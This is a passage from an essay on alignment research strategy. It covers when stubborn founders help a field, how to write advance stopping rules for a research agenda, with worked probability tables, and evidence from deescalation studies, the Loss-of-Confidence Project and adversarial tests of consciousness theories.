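A founder's persistence may help the field even if it is a poor bet for the founder. The philosopher Kevin Zollman formalized this argument in 2010, starting from the history of stomach ulcers. Some doctors suspected bacteria early on, but in 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found none, and most researchers dropped the idea. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that bacteria were a major cause, so the community had been too quick to believe one misleading study.

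In Zollman's model, scientists choose between two methods without knowing which succeeds more often. Each uses the method they currently believe is better, shares the results with some colleagues, and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. If an unlucky run of results convinces everyone that the better method is worse, nobody tries it again, so the evidence that would correct the mistake never appears.

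Suppose everyone knows that the old method works half the time. The new one works 55 per cent of the time, but researchers initially believe it works 60 per cent of the time. A flexible researcher gives this belief the weight of five earlier trials. There is about a 26 per cent chance that the next ten trials produce four or fewer successes, which would lower the researcher's estimate below 50 per cent. If flexible researchers shared all their results, they would abandon the new method together. A stubborn researcher, who gives the initial belief the weight of 50 trials, would continue even after one success in ten and keep producing data for the others.

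If the new method works only 40 per cent of the time, typical results lower the flexible researcher's estimate to 50 per cent after five trials and the stubborn researcher's after 50. Somebody whose belief weighs as much as 5,000 trials would need 5,000 trials to reach the same estimate. Stubbornness helps when it keeps an option open long enough for better evidence to arrive, but it does harm when the belief outweighs all the evidence the field can produce in time.

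Zollman found that his simulated scientific communities were more reliable when scientists had either strong initial beliefs or limited communication, because each preserved useful disagreement. Combining the two did harm, because the scientists disagreed for too long. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that limited communication helps only when learning is hard, with few researchers, small samples and methods of similar quality. In a 2024 model by Nathan Gabriel and O'Connor, scientists sometimes disregarded results that clashed with their beliefs. A moderate bias of this kind often helped the group, but a strong one hurt it.

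These results come from simulations, and real founders can invent a third method or redefine success. Still, some stubbornness could well be useful in alignment because it is a small field where learning is hard. But evidence for a theoretical agenda can be scarce. If the agenda gets one clear test a year, a founder whose belief weighs as much as 50 trials will take 50 years to give it up. A founder can shorten this time by choosing goals that produce more tests, as ARC did, or by holding the belief less firmly. Publishing failures also matters because the stubborn scientists in the model help the others only by sharing their results.

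MIRI held strong convictions and kept its results private, a combination that did harm in Zollman's simulations, but its founders limited the damage by stopping. The rest of the field may then have given up on similar work too readily. Responding to Wentworth's 2024 essay, a researcher whom MIRI had once supported wrote that many people took MIRI's failure as a sign that every such approach was doomed. Soares had not ruled out that his team had carried out a sound idea badly, and nobody outside MIRI had the results to check.

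## Setting a stopping rule before commitment grows

A stubborn founder can help a field, provided that something eventually stops the founders who are wrong. A stopping rule is a condition, written down in advance, under which a project ends or its owner has to justify it again. It is easiest to set at the start, before the researcher has students, software and a reputation that depend on the project.

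### What to write down

The rule fits on one page and has four entries.

1. Say what success would look like and how soon to expect it. Ines could write that goal recovery will predict a model's behaviour in unfamiliar settings better than a linear probe does. She could add that a sound version of the agenda has a one in five chance of getting there in any given year.
2. Name an observation that would count against the agenda. For Ines this might be losing to the probe on three models in a row. She should also list whatever would make the comparison unfair, such as too little access to a model's internals, because excuses come more easily after a loss.
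3. Fix the review date. "March 2030" works. "When the software is mature" doesn't, because Ines decides when the software is mature.
4. Name the person who decides. It should be someone who can refuse to renew the funding and gains nothing if the project continues.

A researcher already seven years in can still write this page, but will have a lot at stake when making the estimates. Ines could ask a colleague who uses the rival method to estimate the yearly rate, then explain in writing where she disagrees.

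Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which lost about six months to a poor measure of progress on autoencoders, now uses a short version of such a rule. When its researchers explore a new direction, they aim for good evidence within two weeks on whether it is working, and drop it if they see no promising signs. They set the period beforehand and check in when it ends, ideally with someone outside the project. By then they should be able to show that their findings help with some objective task, which they may choose afterwards. If they have found no such task, they can extend the time, but the team advises them to limit the extension and not to take a second one.

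The team calls two weeks an ambitious target and says that some research needs longer, such as designing new architectures, where feedback is slower. Researchers with fresh ideas or signs of progress can continue past the deadline, as long as they make a deliberate decision to do so. Those who fail with one approach can spend the next two weeks on another approach to the same problem. The team bases this advice on its own experience and doesn't compare projects with and without deadlines. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which the DeepMind team considers unusually good at exploratory work, mostly follows its curiosity and uses objective tasks as a final check.

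Ines would learn almost nothing about her agenda as a whole from a two-week check. If a sound agenda has a one in five chance of a result each year, two weeks without one would lower a 50 per cent estimate that hers is sound to about 49.8 per cent. The review period has to match how quickly the work can produce results.

### Calculating when to stop

In the earlier worked example, the founder's agenda starts with a 50 per cent chance of being workable and, if it is, has a 20 per cent chance of producing a result each year. After n years without a result, the chance that it is workable is 0.8ⁿ / (0.8ⁿ + 1). The table compares this figure with those for a researcher who expects a 5 per cent yearly rate and for one who thinks 20 and 5 per cent equally likely.

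| Years without a result | Yearly rate of 20% | Yearly rate of 5% | Either rate, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 49% | 47% |
| 2 | 39% | 47% | 44% |
| 3 | 34% | 46% | 41% |
| 4 | 29% | 45% | 38% |
| 5 | 25% | 44% | 36% |

If the founder agreed at the start to stop when the old agenda's chance fell below 30 per cent, which is the rival agenda's chance in that example, they would stop after year four. A founder who needs a year to retool should set a lower threshold. With five years left at the review, staying and switching are equally good when the old agenda's chance is about 26 per cent, so that founder would stop after year five.

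The second column shows how a founder can escape the stopping rule. After five years without results, the founder says that the work was harder than expected and that the realistic rate was always 5 per cent a year. This raises the chance that the agenda is workable from 25 to 44 per cent, although the only evidence since the start is five years of failure. At the new rate, that chance would not fall below 30 per cent until year 17. The expected rate has to be fixed at the start because the founder may sincerely believe the new figure.

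A founder who decides that the agenda is slow must also accept a lower chance of a result. At 5 per cent a year, the chance of a result in the next five years is only 9.9 per cent, against 17.7 per cent for switching to the rival. A rule about the chance of a result in the time left is therefore harder to dodge than a rule about whether the agenda is workable. The founder can still dodge it by deciding that all alignment work is slow. If the rival's rate is also set at 5 per cent, staying gives the better chance, by 9.9 to 5.6 per cent, so the page should record the rival's rate as well.

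Founders who don't know how fast results should come can include that uncertainty in the rule, as in the last column. The estimate there falls more slowly, because each year without results is also evidence that the slow rate was the right one, and it drops below 30 per cent after year eight. This founder gets twice as long as the one who wrote 20 per cent, but had to ask for the extra time before the failures began, when a funder could still refuse it.

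Events can also interrupt the work. If Ines loses access to the models for a year, that year provides no evidence about goal recovery, so the decider can postpone the review by a year. The yearly rate should stay the same.

### Whether stopping rules change decisions

The arithmetic doesn't help a founder who ignores the result. Management researchers have tested several ways to get people to abandon failing projects, usually with the kind of investment exercise that Staw introduced.

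*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways to reduce commitment to a failing project. One of the three most effective was to set minimum targets that would lead to a change of policy if the project missed them, which is very close to a stopping rule. Another was to make bad outcomes less threatening to the person deciding. A research funder could do this by promising a year's salary for retooling to anyone who stops on the agreed terms.

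Their findings on accountability look weaker. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one replication, from 2021, in which Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether it matters if people are held accountable for how they decide or for how things turn out. They followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and did not find the original effects, so they tried again with a stronger version. FORRT records the replication as failed. It lists no attempt to replicate the finding about minimum targets, so the evidence for that finding is the original study.

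The main evidence against stopping rules comes from people who make such decisions for a living. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, gave senior executives experimental decisions about new products that had failed after launch. The executives showed a strong bias towards carrying on. The researchers tried five ways to reduce it. Better information did not help much, and neither did having executives commit at launch to a decision rule they had specified themselves.

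This result matters because the easiest rule to set up is one that the founder both writes and applies. The two studies may differ because Simonson and Staw's targets came with a consequence, whereas executives who had written their own rule could reinterpret it. The founder who changes 20 per cent to 5 per cent does the same. Neither study is about researchers, who have more room to reinterpret a rule than executives do because most alignment work gives less clear feedback than a product launch.

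So the fourth entry, who decides, probably accounts for much of the rule's effect. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested this in a working organisation because most earlier research had used students. They found conditional support for taking later decisions away from the person who made the first one, but none for another common prescription, lowering the risk that a project fails.

A new decision maker may still dislike seeing someone else's investment go to waste, as Arkes and Blumer's aircraft question suggested. The papers given to Ines's decider for the agenda review should therefore include the number of years without a result, which is evidence, but not how much was invested in those years.

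### Scientists who lose confidence quietly

Without a stopping rule, scientists who stop believing in their own work often tell nobody. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) reports evidence of this from the two-part Loss-of-Confidence Project.

One project invited psychologists to publish a statement about a finding of their own that they no longer trusted. The problem had to lie in the study's theory, design or analysis, and the person had to take responsibility for it. Failed replications by other people didn't count. The project's website drew about 4,700 page views and the public comments were very positive, but only six statements arrived in the first eight months. Seven more followed after the team posted an early version of its paper.

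Christopher Chabris reported in 1992 that chess masters rely more on the right side of the brain to recognise positions. He later wrote that he and his co-author had tried several rules for discarding unusual data and picked an uncommon one that suited their hypothesis. Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine changed their minds much faster. After a colleague who wanted to use their published data for a workshop questioned their statistical model, they checked it over a couple of days and asked the journal to retract the article.

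The second part was an anonymous survey of 316 scientists from various fields. Of these, 44 per cent had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, and another 14 per cent weren't sure whether they had. The change of mind was on public record in only 17 per cent of the reported cases, usually in a later paper, a talk or a social media post, with no direct link to the original article. About 12 per cent of the sample, or 38 people, described a case that would have met the project's strict conditions.

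The sample isn't representative. Rohrer and colleagues advertised the survey in online groups for people interested in research methods, who may be more willing than most to doubt their own work. The figures also cover only single findings, which a psychologist can disown and still keep a career. Ines would be disowning most of her career, so public admissions about whole agendas are probably rarer still.

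The most common reason for keeping quiet, given by 68 per cent of those who had done so, was that they didn't feel sure enough. They also said that the finding was too obscure to bother with (46 per cent), that they worried about hurting their co-authors (33 per cent) or that they feared how people would see it (24 per cent). A stopping rule directly addresses the lack of certainty, because the researcher only has to check whether the agreed result arrived by the agreed date and doesn't have to be sure that the agenda is wrong.

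### Two theories of consciousness and one agreed test

Consciousness researchers have used an elaborate method, adversarial collaboration, to hold scientists to tests of their own theories. Researchers with opposing views design an experiment together and agree beforehand what each outcome would mean.

One competition tested two theories of consciousness against each other. Global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene champions, holds that people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely, and gives the front of the brain a central part. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself, and its supporters expect to find it mainly towards the back of the brain. *‘Outlandish’ competition seeks the brain’s source of consciousness* (Reardon, 2019) reports that each man agreed to admit he was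 wrong, "at least to some extent", if the results went against him. Tononi already doubted that the experiments could rule out every part of his theory.

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in Nature, in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Neutral teams used three methods to record the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. These teams also analysed the data, and the group had publicly registered the criteria for passing and failing.

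Both theories passed some tests and failed important ones. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was largely missing. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible, but they did not.

Neither side conceded when the results were publicly announced in June 2023, according to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023). Melanie Boly, a supporter of integrated information theory, said the results corroborated its overall claim and suggested that "sampling limitations" might explain the missing synchrony. Dehaene suspected that people's minds had wandered, so they hadn't noticed the picture disappear. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had advised the project's leaders,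 had warned them to expect this. In his experience, adversaries faced with an awkward result don't change their minds, and instead "their IQ leaps 15 points" as they find ways to explain it.

Boly's excuse has some merit, because doctors had placed 472 electrodes in the front region of patients' brains and only 12 in the early visual areas that her theory's prediction concerned. Dehaene's is weaker. Ferrante and colleagues point out that other areas did respond when the pictures vanished, and that the front of the brain responded strongly when the same pictures appeared, so poor sensitivity is an unlikely explanation. Wandering minds could still be the explanation. But both camps had accepted the methods as the best available before they saw any data, and they should have raised wandering minds or sparse electrodes then.

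The experiment also left each theory's main idea untested. The predictions were about where and when brain activity occurs, and a theorist can change those details and keep the mathematical or computational core. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* applies Lakatos's criteria to the experiment and judges all three predictions to be quite peripheral. Ines's rule has the same fault. If goal recovery loses to a probe on three models, she can blame the software and keep her assumption that a model has one stable goal. A better rule would test that assumption. She could recover a goal from half of a model's behaviour, check whether it predicts the other half, and agree that repeated failure with several recovery methods counts against the assumption.

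Nobody had the job of deciding, either. The paper gives separate space to the neutral team and to each side, and invites readers to weigh the evidence themselves. Supporters of workspace theory have since published their own reading of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*. Hakwan Lau, a critic with his own theory, told The New York Times (2025) that he didn't get the impression the results had "done anything to the theories". Supporters of both theories have signed up to another joint test, in monkeys and mice, described in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026).

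Other adversarial collaborations have changed people's minds somewhat more. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, heard from 29 scholars from 13 of these projects. About 34 per cent reported a change in their beliefs, 24 per cent reported none, and for 41 per cent the answer was complicated. One team found that its own choice of analysis had partly caused the contradiction it was trying to resolve. These figures probably make the method look more effective than it is, because replies came only from people whose projects reached publication or came close.

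The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025) that a theory's main supporters are very unlikely to give it up whatever the outcome of a test, but that the field can still move ahead because everyone else is watching. Outsiders such as funders and prospective students may change their minds, and they can use the result of an agreed test without waiting for the theory's founder to accept it.

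In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a crate of wine that science would find the basis of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. In 2023, on the night the results of a test of integrated information theory were announced, Koch admitted that science hadn't found it and paid up. The bet set a deadline for a specific claim, gave a rival a reason to hold Koch to it, and could be settled without brain scans. But it only obliged Koch to admit that his forecast had failed. He supported integrated information theory before the test and is now working on a new test.

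An alignment researcher can get most of the benefit in much less than the seven years the consciousness project took. Ines and someone who compares saved model copies could agree on one model and one question, then have a third person run both methods. They would send the result to the funder, who would already have said what each outcome would mean for the next grant.

### Guarding against stopping too early

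A stopping rule will sometimes end a good project. If workable agendas each have a 20 per cent chance of producing a result in any year, 41 per cent of them will produce nothing in four years, and the rule in the worked example would stop all of those. If the founder overestimated the chance and it were really 10 per cent, the rule would stop 66 per cent. The founder should accept some of these losses, since the time goes to something with better prospects, but other people may want the agenda to survive.

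The same rule also prevents a more common mistake, quitting after one bad year. Suppose the founder has five years in all, and the first produces nothing. The agenda still has a 44 per cent chance of being workable, and staying gives a 26 per cent chance of a result in the remaining four years. Switching to the rival, which takes a year of retooling, gives a 15 per cent chance. A discouraged founder, or a funder who reads one disappointing report, could easily make the wrong choice. With a review date in year four, neither has to reopen the question every time an experiment fails. Only the observation in the second entry, or news that somebody else has solved the problem, should end the project sooner.

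*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that attachment to past investment may be useful to individuals because it encourages them to learn. Someone who dropped every difficult skill after the first run of poor results would learn few. Setting a review date also protects a beginner from quitting too early, but only until that date.

A slow agenda needs a slow stopping rule, which the founder has to declare at the outset. Someone who wants 30 years to pursue an idea that starts at 50 per cent, with the same 30 per cent threshold, has to write down a yearly rate of about 2.8 per cent. That isn't dishonest, and the pioneers of neural networks might have had to write something similar. From that rate, a funder can work out in the first year that the chance of a result within five years is under 7 per cent. A funder who expects much more capable AI systems within those five years may decline, while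 one who wants a few long shots may still fund it.

Finally, the page should say what would justify restarting the agenda. Otherwise, people may keep dismissing it after conditions change, as the chess specialists did with a plan that had failed once. Ines could write that goal recovery deserves another look if researchers find models whose aims stay the same across settings. She should also leave the software and the failed attempts where others can check them, which was not possible with MIRI's private results.
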